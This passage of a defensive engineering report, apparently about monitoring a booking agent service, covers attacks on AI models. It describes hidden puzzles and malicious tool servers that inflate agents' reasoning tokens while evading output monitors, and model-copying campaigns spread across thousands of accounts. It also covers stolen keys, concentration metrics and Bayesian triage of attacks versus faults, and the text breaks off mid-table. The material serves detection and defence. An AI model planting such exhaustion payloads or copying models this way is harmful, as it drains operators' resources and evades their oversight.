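An attacker can make an agent slow and expensive without sending it many requests. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering a user's question. The model spends reasoning tokens on the puzzle, usually out of the user's sight, and then answers the question. For OpenAI's o1 model, average reasoning rose from 570 to 7,150 tokens on one set of questions (13-fold) and from 160 to 7,440 on another (46-fold), with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell in some other tests, including from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 on a set of murder mysteries.

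The attack also worked on coding agents. Puzzles in a file of instructions for the agent multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent. The resulting programs still passed all their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrails, and none flagged the planted text. They measured the slowdown in tokens. At 100 tokens a second, an extra 7,000 would add 70 seconds.

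*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack carried out by the tool itself. A malicious tool server presents the job as having several stages and requires a long list of numbers from the agent at each one. After the last stage, it returns the correct result. With Llama-3.3-70B on one benchmark, output per task rose from 260 to 81,830 tokens, while the share of tasks that succeeded fell only from 98.1% to 96.2%. Across all tests, the increase ranged from about 66-fold to 658-fold.

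Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560, and an ordinary workload running on the same hardware lost about half its speed. Monitors that read the agent's output or the whole session flagged under 3% of the attacks. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped how much the attack could consume, but it tended to use whatever they allowed. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator, on tasks that needed only one tool, so the figures may differ in a real service.

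At Wrenfield, neither attack would initially raise the timeout rate or lower the completion rate by much. The number of tool calls might not stand out either. If a malicious tool turned one call into six, a session would make 13 calls instead of 8, well short of the threefold rise in AWS's rule. Tokens are a better signal, but Wrenfield should track reasoning and output tokens separately from input. In the first o1 test, the 13-fold rise in reasoning tokens less than doubled the total, because the model also read more than 7,000 input tokens per question. A rule that fires at five times the average total would have missed the attack.

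| | Too much demand | Retry storm | Exhaustion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | Up | Normal | Normal |
| Attempts per tool call | Normal until timeouts begin | Up wherever sessions need the failing tool | Normal |
| Reasoning and output tokens per session | Normal | Normal or slightly up | Many times higher in sessions that share a page or tool |
| Tool timeouts | Up | Up, even after the tool recovers | Normal at first |
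| Completion rate | Down | Down | Nearly normal at first |

Token counts help distinguish the attacks from overload, which slows the model down without making it write more. Once an attack has exhausted shared hardware, the two are harder to tell apart because sessions that never touched the malicious page or tool also slow down. These sessions still have normal token counts, so an investigator should start with the sessions that produce the most tokens and look for a page or tool they share.

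AWS recommends sending anomalies that follow a particular agent to its developers, and those unrelated to agent behaviour to operations staff. Under that rule, an exhaustion attack, in which a malicious tool drives up an agent's calls and tokens, would reach the developers as a case of inefficient reasoning. They could easily shorten a prompt and leave the tool in place. A harmless tool update that returned results in small pieces would also raise both counts, so someone has to read what the tool asked the agent to write to tell the two apart. In a hotel search, a request for thousands of consecutive numbers would be suspicious because the search has no use for them, while splitting a long list of hotels into pages is ordinary.

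## When a few users send most of the queries

Query concentration is how unevenly use is spread across accounts. It can jump because a thief is using a customer's key, a customer's program is stuck in a loop, or a large company has just signed up. An attacker with thousands of accounts can send a large part of the traffic without raising concentration.

### Measures of concentration

Let s(i) be the share of the hour's queries that account i sends, with the busiest account first, and let n be the number of accounts. The usual measures are

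```
share of the top k accounts:   C(k) = s(1) + s(2) + … + s(k)
Herfindahl index:              H = Σ s(i)²
Gini coefficient:              G = Σ (n + 1 − 2i) s(i) / n
entropy:                       E = − Σ s(i) ln s(i)
```

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to study market power, is the chance that two queries picked at random come from the same account. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally busy accounts that would give the same index. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 for equal use to almost 1 when one account sends everything. Entropy falls as use becomes more concentrated, from a maximum of ln n when n accounts are equally busy.

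For Wrenfield's 4,000 accounts, the measures compare as follows when everyone else shares the remaining queries equally:

| | Equal use | One account sends 20% | 400 accounts send 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% (40 accounts) | 1% | 20.8% | 2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.00025 | 0.040 | 0.00028 |
| 1/H | 4,000 | 25 | 3,600 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 8.29 | 7.14 | 8.25 |

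One account sending 2,000 of the 10,000 queries multiplies the Herfindahl index by 160, but 400 accounts sending five queries each, also 2,000 in total, raise it by only 11%.

The Herfindahl index squares each account's share, so it depends almost entirely on the largest accounts and is good for catching a single runaway account. The Gini coefficient reacts strongly to accounts that hardly use the service. Adding 4,000 dormant accounts to the equal case would raise it from 0 to 0.5 and leave the Herfindahl index unchanged. An operator who uses the Gini coefficient therefore has to decide first whether to count dormant accounts.

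Quiet hours distort the Herfindahl index. If 100 different accounts each open one session after 3 a.m., the index is 0.01, forty times its value under equal use in the daytime, although nobody is using the service heavily. A corrected version removes this effect by counting only pairs of different queries:

```
H' = Σ x(i) (x(i) − 1) / ( N (N − 1) )
```

Here x(i) is the account's number of queries and N is the total. For the 100 single sessions, H' is zero.

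Honest use is so uneven in practice that no alarm on the index would detect the 400 accounts. If it were equal, a detector could find them, because chance would move the index by less than 1% from hour to hour.

### Why normal use is already uneven

*ServeGen* (2025) analyses production traffic in which 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests to a language model service. Even if those 29 were equally busy, the Herfindahl index would be 0.9²/29, or 0.028. An operator who set the alert threshold by assuming that all clients send the same number of requests would get an alert every hour.

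A new account that took 20% of that traffic would raise the index to about 0.058, which is easy to spot. But if 400 new accounts split the same 20%, the index would fall to about 0.018, because their queries would dilute the big clients' shares. A campaign spread over many accounts can therefore make use look more equal than before.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most users sent few requests and a small number sent many. Most models got the majority of their traffic from relatively few users, and the number of users could differ by orders of magnitude between models with similar numbers of requests. Wrenfield's 20 country agents might differ in the same way, so each needs its own baseline for concentration.

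The largest customers also make the index volatile. *ServeGen* attributes most shifts in the whole workload to changes in the request rates of a few top clients. If Wrenfield's largest customer normally sends 10% of the queries and one morning sends 11%, that change alone adds 0.0021 to the Herfindahl index. A small account that goes from 2 sessions an hour to 60 adds only about 0.00004, even though a thirtyfold rise is far more suspicious.

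Comparing each account with its own past would catch the small account at once. But checking 4,000 accounts every hour means 96,000 tests a day, and at a nominal three standard deviations about 130 of them would be false alarms. If each account opened an average of 2.5 sessions an hour at random, a limit of 14 would reduce false alarms to roughly one a month across the whole service. Real customers work in bursts, so the practical limit would be higher, though probably well below 60.

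For busy customers, the lengths of requests and replies are more useful to monitor than the number of requests. *ServeGen* found that top clients were notably stable in everything except their request rate, and illustrated this with four clients over 48 hours. If that holds over longer periods, a customer's volume needs wide limits, while a change in the usual length of its requests or replies deserves attention even when volume is normal.

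A new account has no earlier usage to compare against. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on the copying of AI models, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, track how usage compares with subscriptions, and look for throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. Wrenfield could compare each new account with the first weeks of earlier customers, which would catch accounts with unusually heavy early use but not those that start slowly.

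### Loops, scrapers and company accounts

Once an account or a set of accounts stands out, its history and requests help to identify the cause:

| Cause | Accounts | Requests | Timing and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | One established account that changes abruptly | Tasks new to that customer, often alongside the old ones | New addresses, unusual hours |
| Model copying | Hundreds or thousands, many of them new | Variations on a few templates, or other people's conversations | Coordinated, often through relays |
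| Scraping through a tool | One or several | Places, dates or products in sequence | Steady, with little daily rhythm |
| Looping client | One, usually on one version of its software | Nearly identical | Regular intervals, day and night |
| Shared company account | One established account | Varied, but about one company's business | Working hours, company network |
| Legitimate heavy user | One that grew gradually | A stable mix | Volume varies, other habits stay the same |

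A looping client is a customer's program that keeps sending the same request. Suppose Wrenfield changes the format of its confirmation codes, and one customer's program no longer recognises them. The program treats each booking change as failed and opens another session. If each session lasts 30 seconds and the program waits for it to end before opening the next, one copy opens 120 sessions an hour. Running 21 copies in parallel opens about 2,500 an hour, which is 20% of the new total.

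On the dashboard, this looks just like the single account in the table of measures. The requests show that a program sent them, since all 2,500 have the same text apart from dates and booking numbers. The program's owner would have no reason to hide, so a phone call may be the quickest way to check.

Scraping means collecting a company's data in bulk, here by having the agent search for it. A competitor might want Wrenfield's prices at 5,000 hotels for the next 30 nights, or 150,000 prices in all. If each session makes eight searches, and each search returns 20 hotels for one night, the job takes about 940 sessions. Spread over a day, that is 39 sessions an hour, or 0.4% of the queries, and no concentration alarm would fire. Wrenfield should count the different hotels and dates that each account looks up, and how many bookings follow. Google Cloud's documentation has a similar example, a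 session that lists a catalogue.

Company accounts are harder to judge because resellers imitate them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was new and had a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies also used by a banned network of accounts. Variety in the requests would not have distinguished it from an ordinary employer's account. At Wrenfield, a real employer's staff would mostly travel to its own offices and clients, while a reseller's customers would have no such destinations in common.

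### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string that a program sends to identify its account. Anyone who copies the key can use the service at the owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a thriving black market in stolen keys. Attackers regularly steal them from One API and New API, platforms popular with users in countries with censorship, by exploiting default passwords, weak authentication and other known flaws.

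Anthropic reports that criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole companies' AI keys from those companies' software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an online identity service.

After a thief has used a stolen account for three weeks, its rolling 14-day median reflects the thief's traffic, so that traffic no longer looks unusual. Volume limits may not help either, since a thief can keep to the owner's usual number of sessions. But one session is enough to raise suspicion if someone starts using a retailer's account from an unfamiliar network to ask about a stranger's itinerary.

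The thief may instead take Wrenfield's own key to its model supplier. None of the resulting traffic passes through Wrenfield's software, so all four signals stay normal while the bill rises. Wrenfield can detect the theft by comparing its traces with the supplier's usage figures. Its 10,000 sessions make 90,000 model calls an hour, so if the supplier charges for 108,000, 18,000 calls are missing from the traces. These could be retries that Wrenfield's software failed to record, and an engineer can check the code for that before anyone replaces the key.

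### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions. In a copying campaign, a competitor distils someone else's model without permission, which requires many answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of running distillation campaigns against Claude. It counts more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. The total was over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account.

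Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Other firms that had seen the same actors confirmed some of these links. The DeepSeek accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

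The post includes no underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The three US agencies name the same companies and others in their advisory, but they may have relied partly on what AI companies told them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports this practice. It describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language, but does not say how many accounts sent them. The extraction attempts it disrupted came from companies and researchers around the world. It warns that a competitor could also copy a specialised model, such as one tuned for financial analysis. A booking agent might also be worth copying.

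In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Accounts associated with those employees also used third-party routers to hide where the requests came from, the Taipei Times (2026) reports.

The clearest example of a campaign that a concentration check would miss came in July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says this reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity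 on 1 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time it fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI links a core cluster to people working for Moonshot, but CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this.

Anthropic's September report gives enough figures to compare that campaign with several others:

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
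|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI, July 2026 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 2 |
| Moonshot, relaying requests to Claude | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi, against Claude | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu, against Claude | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 282 |
| Alibaba, against Claude, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |

The Zhipu average assumes that all the counted requests went through the 273 accounts. An exchange with Claude is closer to a single model call than to a whole Wrenfield session, so the figure to compare it with is the 22.5 model calls that the average Wrenfield account makes in a normal hour. The users in the campaign against OpenAI would have been among Wrenfield's quietest customers. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July, yet even its accounts averaged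 36 exchanges an hour if they ran around the clock. A few accounts may have been much busier than the average, but a per-account limit would have missed most of this traffic.

In some campaigns, the text also looked ordinary. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were silently forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude, while Xiaomi replayed users' conversations with its own models. Because these requests came from people doing real work, a search for repetitive templates would have found fewer matches.

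Spreading requests across accounts defeats per-account counts, so Anthropic has also reduced what each account can extract. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the context that precedes the reasoning of Anthropic's newest models, which copiers had done to expose that reasoning. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99%. These protections work on each request, so an attacker gains less by adding accounts.

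### An early detector of copying

Researchers were looking for signs of model copying in query patterns well before these campaigns. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) studied attacks on classifiers, such as a model that recognises the digit in an image. In one known attack, the attacker has the target label a small set of real images and trains a substitute model on the answers. The attacker then makes a new image from each old one by shifting its pixels up or down by a fixed amount, using the substitute to choose the shifts, and submits the new images for labels. The collection doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

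The attacker's queries are mostly small, systematic changes to earlier ones, which ordinary customers have little reason to send. PRADA raises an alarm when the distribution of one client's successive queries departs from a normal distribution. In tests by Juuti and colleagues, it detected every earlier extraction attack with no false positives.

That result depended on the attackers having no large stock of natural samples, so that they had to manufacture queries. PRADA also analyzed each client separately. The campaigns of 2026 would defeat it because Xiaomi had real conversations to submit, and because four prompts per user are too few to show a distribution. An operator can still look for unnatural regularity, but has to do it across groups of accounts.

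### Grouping accounts

An operator forms groups by linking accounts that share a characteristic that unrelated customers rarely share. If Wrenfield links the 400 accounts correctly and counts them as one customer, the Herfindahl index returns to 0.040 and the campaign is as visible as a single runaway account.

Shared payment details are a natural first sign to check for linked accounts, but a careful attacker uses different details for each account. One of Alibaba's two main pools, with nearly 5,000 accounts, used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary home connections. A shared network address is also weak evidence of a link, because many unrelated people can use the same relay.

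The wording of prompts can link accounts that share neither a card nor an address. Anthropic gives an approximate example of a prompt from one campaign, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but it stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all after the same narrow capability. Because many honest travellers ask for the same thing in nearly the same words, Wrenfield would have to link two accounts by a shared phrase only if the phrase is rare among other users.

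Timing is more useful for confirming that one operator runs a group of accounts than for finding the group. An account that opens five sessions an hour at random has a 43% chance of opening none in a given ten minutes. If all 400 suspected accounts open none in the same ten minutes of a busy afternoon, coincidence is practically impossible, and one operator has probably paused them all. But about two thirds of Wrenfield's ordinary accounts are inactive in any ten minutes, so inactivity alone would flag thousands of innocent customers.

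The way accounts react to outside events can also help identify which ones belong to the same group. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. After Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. If Wrenfield closed 50 suspicious accounts and 50 others soon took over the same volume of similar requests, the replacement accounts would belong in the group too.

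An operator that chains weak links together can group unrelated accounts by mistake. Wrenfield's 4,000 accounts form about 8 million pairs. If one in 2,000 pairs of unrelated accounts shares some feature by coincidence, each account has two false links on average, and random network theory predicts that about 80% of all accounts will be chained into a single group. Such a large group forms only when the average exceeds one false link per account. If Wrenfield requires matches on two independent features, each with the same chance of coincidence, only about two false pairs remain.

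Matching features between accounts are often not independent. Colleagues may share a payment card, an office network, working hours and the wording of a travel policy. More matches of this kind make it more certain that the accounts belong together, but no more likely that the group is hostile.

### What a wrong group costs

Suppose Wrenfield's grouping rule catches 90% of the 400 campaign accounts and wrongly includes 1% of the other 3,600. It flags 360 hostile accounts and 36 honest ones, so one flag in eleven is a mistake. In a month without a campaign, the same rule flags 40 accounts, all of them honest. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is a reason to investigate a new group before restricting its members.

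Wrongly flagged customers may also be the ones that matter most to the business. Honest companies with many staff have high volumes and shared features, as coordinated networks do. In the service that *ServeGen* describes, wrongly blocking one of the 29 largest clients would remove an average of 3% of all requests.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, because banning them one at a time is less effective. A wrong attribution therefore affects every account in the group. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Banning accounts this quickly limits the copying but leaves little time for a person to check the decision.

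Some legitimate users face problems even if they aren't banned. 许 reports that customers still pay for requests that Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts blocks by mistake, and that some developers have to update their software to fit the new protections. 许 also reports that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but that rate applies to requests, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic puts an innocent account in the wrong group.

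A correctly identified group can also include innocent people. Resellers' networks carry ordinary customers' requests alongside the copying, and some of their traffic uses keys stolen from legitimate companies. If Wrenfield finds one of its corporate customers in such a group, the customer may be the victim, and closing its account would strand its travellers. Replacing the stolen key would shut out the thief and let the customer keep using the service.

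## Telling an attack from a fault

Suppose Wrenfield's flight search begins to time out. The completion rate drops, and most of the extra sessions come from accounts less than a day old. Somebody may have opened those accounts to flood the search, or a sign-up bug may be making new customers' apps send every request several times.

Both explanations fit, so the operator has to compare how well they fit. If attacks often produce this combination of signals and faults rarely do, the combination is evidence of an attack. Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson used to work out how likely an alert is to be real, also compares two possible causes of a real anomaly:

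```
P(attack | evidence)     P(attack)     P(evidence | attack)
────────────────────  =  ─────────  ×  ────────────────────
P(fault | evidence)      P(fault)      P(evidence | fault)
```

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

### Working the odds

Suppose one in ten of Wrenfield's past anomalies was an attack and the rest were faults, so the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 9. New accounts sent most of the extra sessions in 40% of the attacks but only 2% of the faults, a likelihood ratio of 20. Wrenfield also finds no release or supplier incident in the hour before the timeouts began, which was true of 90% of attacks and 30% of faults, a ratio of 3.

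| Evidence so far | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| New accounts (× 20) | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| No release or supplier incident (× 3) | 60 to 9 | 87% |

The prior matters as much as the clues. At prior odds of 1 to 99, the same two clues would give only 38%.

Figures from telecoms suggest that prior odds of 1 to 9 are a reasonable start for outages. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) attributes 15 of the 188 significant incidents that European authorities reported for 2024, or 8%, to malicious actions. The share was 10% in 2023 and 6% over 2012–2024. But the main malicious causes in 2024 were cable cuts, arson and cable theft, and a booking agent faces different threats. Nearly all of the 2024 reports also concern service outages, so they would rarely include an intruder who quietly copied data. Odds of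 1 to 9 may be about right for a rise in timeouts but are probably too low for a rise in attempts to open other customers' bookings, so Wrenfield should keep a separate prior for each signal.

Incident records from AI services also suggest that faults are the more likely cause, though they don't provide a base rate for attacks. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's model-serving system into four categories. The software that runs the models accounted for about 60%, infrastructure for 20%, model configuration for 16% and operational mistakes for 4%. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also about Microsoft, names infrastructure as the primary cause. The first study has no category for attacks, so an incident caused by one would have been recorded as a fault.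 In one of its cases, bursts of traffic with unusually demanding settings overwhelmed the servers. The engineers treated this as a capacity problem and responded partly by throttling individual clients, but a deliberate flood could have looked the same.

### Clues that overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent given the cause. Suppose Wrenfield finds a third clue: the extra sessions come from networks it has never seen before. In its past incidents, this was ten times as common in attacks as in faults. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 600 to 9, or a 98.5% probability of an attack.

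But new accounts usually come from unfamiliar networks, whatever the cause. Suppose that among incidents dominated by new accounts, unfamiliar networks appeared in 95% of attacks and 80% of faults. The right ratio is then 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and the probability only rises from 87% to 89%. Treating the clue as independent would cut the estimated chance of a fault from 11% to 1.5%. For each new clue B, the operator needs its ratio given the clues A already counted:

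```
ratio to multiply by  =  P(B | A, attack) / P(B | A, fault)
```

The four signals overlap in the same way. If the flight search times out, fewer sessions complete, so the drop in the completion rate adds almost no evidence beyond the timeouts. One bug in the sign-up process could affect all 200 new accounts, so they are not 200 separate clues.

Dependence between signals can also make a combination stronger evidence of an attack than the individual signals. New accounts are common, and so are long-standing customers who know the names of Wrenfield's internal tools. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for an hour-old account that already asks for those tools by name.

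### Observations that separate the two

| Observation | More likely under an attack | More likely under a fault | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | No link to a release or supplier incident | Minutes after a release, or during a supplier's incident | An attacker can poison a release |
| Accounts | A few, or many that are new or linked | In proportion to their use of the broken part | A popular new feature also brings many new accounts |
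| Regions | Out of line with where customers live | Wherever the release or supplier operates | Proxies hide locations, and local news can cause a surge |
| Text | Many wordings of one aim | As varied as ordinary requests | A cancelled flight makes honest requests alike |
| Error types | Policy refusals, "too many requests" | Internal server errors | A successful flood also causes server errors |
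| Effect of a countermeasure | The activity moves to other accounts or wordings | A rollback ends it, and account limits barely change it | An intermittent fault can stop by itself |

Error types are quick to check. In the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, status code 500, an internal server error, was the main symptom in 115 of 156. Request timeouts (code 408) accounted for 16, "service unavailable" (503) for 14 and "too many requests" (429) for five, so a wave of 429s is unusual for a fault. But a 429 means a service has received more requests than it will accept, and a surge of legitimate users can cause that as easily as an attacker. Wrenfield's supplier may also return a 429 because Wrenfield has used up its own quota.

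The spread of a problem across components is a less reliable way to tell an attack from a fault. About 96% of the Microsoft incidents affected a single endpoint, one of the addresses through which programs reach a model, so simultaneous trouble in seemingly unrelated parts of a service might suggest a coordinated attack. But those parts may share a dependency that nobody has thought of.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

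Cloudflare (2025), which relays web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks, described an outage that its engineers at first mistook for an attack. At 11:05 UTC, they changed the access permissions in a database. Every five minutes, a query on that database produced a file listing the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. Where the change had taken effect, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file grew beyond the software's limit of 200 traits. The software crashed when it loaded the file, and customers' sites began to return errors at 11:28.

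The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, so each run of the query could produce a good or a bad file. The whole network recovered and then failed again, which was very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its own infrastructure, went down at about the same time. The engineers had also recently seen a series of very large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until legitimate users can't reach it, and they worried that this was another.

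Between 11:32 and 13:05, they tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts to restore a storage service that appeared to be the source of the problem. By 13:37, they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. It is unclear how much the mistaken suspicion delayed the fix.

The suspicion was reasonable. Suppose attackers also take down the status page in 20% of attacks, and an unrelated failure takes it down in 1% of faults. The likelihood ratio is then 20, and with prior odds of 1 to 9 for an attack, the probability of an attack is 69%. The status page failure later turned out to be a coincidence. The 1% figure may be too low in general, because any large outage sends many customers to the status page and can overload it. If the figure is 5%, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to 31%.

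Other evidence pointed towards a fault. The errors began 23 minutes after an internal change. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025), observing from outside, saw HTTP 500 responses, which indicated failures in server processing rather than network connections. A list of every change in the previous hour would have included the one responsible, but also many others at a company that makes changes constantly.

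The intermittent failures also made countermeasures hard to judge. If half the files were good, an engineer who limited some accounts while the network was down would have seen it recover with the next file half the time, even though the limit did nothing. Applying a countermeasure to a random half of the affected traffic avoids this problem, because a pause in the fault then helps both halves equally.

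On the older version of Cloudflare's software, the bad file caused no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, and would also have had reason to suspect an attack. If Wrenfield had counted those blocks as guardrail firings, a database change at another company would have sharply raised its trigger rate.

### Attacks first taken for something else

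Claude Code made the opposite mistake on 24 March 2026, taking an attack for a fault after an engineer's laptop froze under 11,000 copies of a Python process. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces their conversation. The engineer restarted the laptop and asked Claude Code what had happened. It said the encoded commands on the screen were "not malware", because coding tools often pass code in that form, and blamed a runaway loop, probably one of its own. It also drew on records of a forced shutdown earlier that day, which the engineer thought was a separate matter. Later it blamed an automatic code editor update.

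After 27 minutes, a search of the installed packages found the real cause. Someone had uploaded a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a package that routes calls to language models, to the public index of Python packages. The poisoned version contained a file that ran whenever Python started, collected passwords and keys, and tried to send them to an outside server.

Each clue that Claude Code relied on was about as likely under an attack as under a fault, so its conclusion depended on the low prior probability of an attack. FutureSearch similarly notes how unlikely it is to be the first known victim. But a single direct observation can outweigh a very low prior. Suppose only one such crash in 1,000 comes from malware, and a hidden program that collects passwords is 100,000 times as likely to turn up after an attack as after an ordinary bug. Finding one raises the probability of an attack from 0.1%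 to 99%. An investigator should therefore look early for evidence that would be almost impossible under one explanation, instead of collecting more clues that fit both.

The release was the attack, but the start time suggested a bug. The engineer's computer downloaded the package six minutes after its release, and trouble that soon after a release usually means a bug. The best clue to the attack was that the project's public code repository had no matching version. Wrenfield should therefore check who published a suspicious release as well as when.

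The engineer noticed the malware only because it had a bug. As InfoQ (2026) explains, the file started a second Python process, which ran the file again and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. According to FutureSearch's disclosure post, this was the only sign the engineer would have noticed.

ChatGPT's outages of November 2023 show how an attack can be mistaken for high demand. They began on 7 November, as OpenAI announced a series of new products. According to the technology site The Stack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the cause was interest "far outpacing our expectations". OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) records that on 8 November the company began investigating at 12:03 Pacific time and announced a fix at 12:41, but reported at 17:23 that the outages were continuing. At 19:49, OpenAI attributed them to abnormal traffic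 that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with traffic at once.

The pauses between outages may have made the fix look successful. At Cloudflare, similar pauses had made a fault look like an attack, so intermittent failure alone is weak evidence of either a fault or an attack.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's diagnosis. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, and Krebs on Security (2024) lists OpenAI among its targets for that month. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* reports that US prosecutors named ChatGPT as a target of two men they accuse of 35,000 denial-of-service attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* reports that one user received a 429 error at the time and takes this as consistent with an attack, but this is weaker evidence because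 the surge in demand that Altman described would have produced the same error.

OpenAI has also made the reverse mistake. According to The Stack, its engineers said ChatGPT was so popular at launch that they mistook real users for an attack.

### Flash crowds

A flash crowd is a sudden surge of legitimate visitors to a website. In *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002) looked for features that distinguish flash crowds from attacks. They studied flash crowds on the website of a television show that viewers could play along with and on a site reporting the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. They compared these with password guessing at two sites and attacks on five sites by the Code Red worm, which made infected machines send a harmful request to other web servers.

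They grouped visitors' addresses into clusters, each roughly one network:

| Feature | Flash crowds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that had visited before | 42.7% and 82.9% | 0% to 14.3% |
| Requests per visitor | Lower than usual | Steady, at an abnormal rate |
| Spread over networks | The busiest 10% sent 60% and 90% of requests | In the worm traces, 72% to 100% of networks had only one infected machine |
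| Files requested | A few very popular, with a long tail of others | Mostly one to three |

The share of networks that had visited the site before was one of the strongest features for telling an attack from a legitimate crowd. A legitimate crowd comes largely from big networks where somebody has already used the site, while an attacker uses whatever machines they can hijack. The share of individual visitors who had been to the site before didn't help, because it was low in both kinds of event.

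The same is probably true of accounts on an agent service. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* explains that between 30 March and 1 April 2025, a new feature brought a surge of sign-ups and logins that overloaded a database. An alarm on new accounts would have flagged many of those new users as suspicious. Wrenfield could instead check whether new accounts come from employers and networks where it already has customers. This would not catch a thief with an established customer's key or an attacker who uses residential proxies.

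The drop in requests per visitor applies to agent traffic only where people wait for answers. A travel clerk who pauses for a minute between 30-second sessions opens 40 an hour. If sessions slow to two minutes, the clerk opens only 20, while a script on a timer still opens 40. But a hostile script that waits for each answer slows down too, and legitimate software that retries failed requests sends them faster. In the OpenAI incident, retries by client applications amplified the surge. Wrenfield would have to remove retries from the count before using this feature.

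The mix of tools, destinations and dates is an agent's nearest equivalent of the requested files. A storm in Chicago would bring many questions about Chicago flights, along with hotel changes, refunds and trips elsewhere. An attack that floods the flight search tool might call few other tools. The text of the requests is easier to disguise than this mix, because an attacker can have a language model write a thousand versions of one request.

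The study covers two crowds and seven attack traces from more than twenty years ago, too few to supply likelihood ratios for an agent service. It does show why crowds need a place in the calculation. The earlier estimate of 87% assumed that every anomaly was either an attack or a fault. Suppose instead that 10% are attacks, 70% faults and 20% legitimate surges, and that half of all surges consist mainly of new accounts. Multiplying each prior by the probability of both clues gives a weight, and dividing by the total gives the new probability:

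| Cause | Prior | New accounts | No release or incident | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10% | 40% | 90% | 0.036 | 28% |
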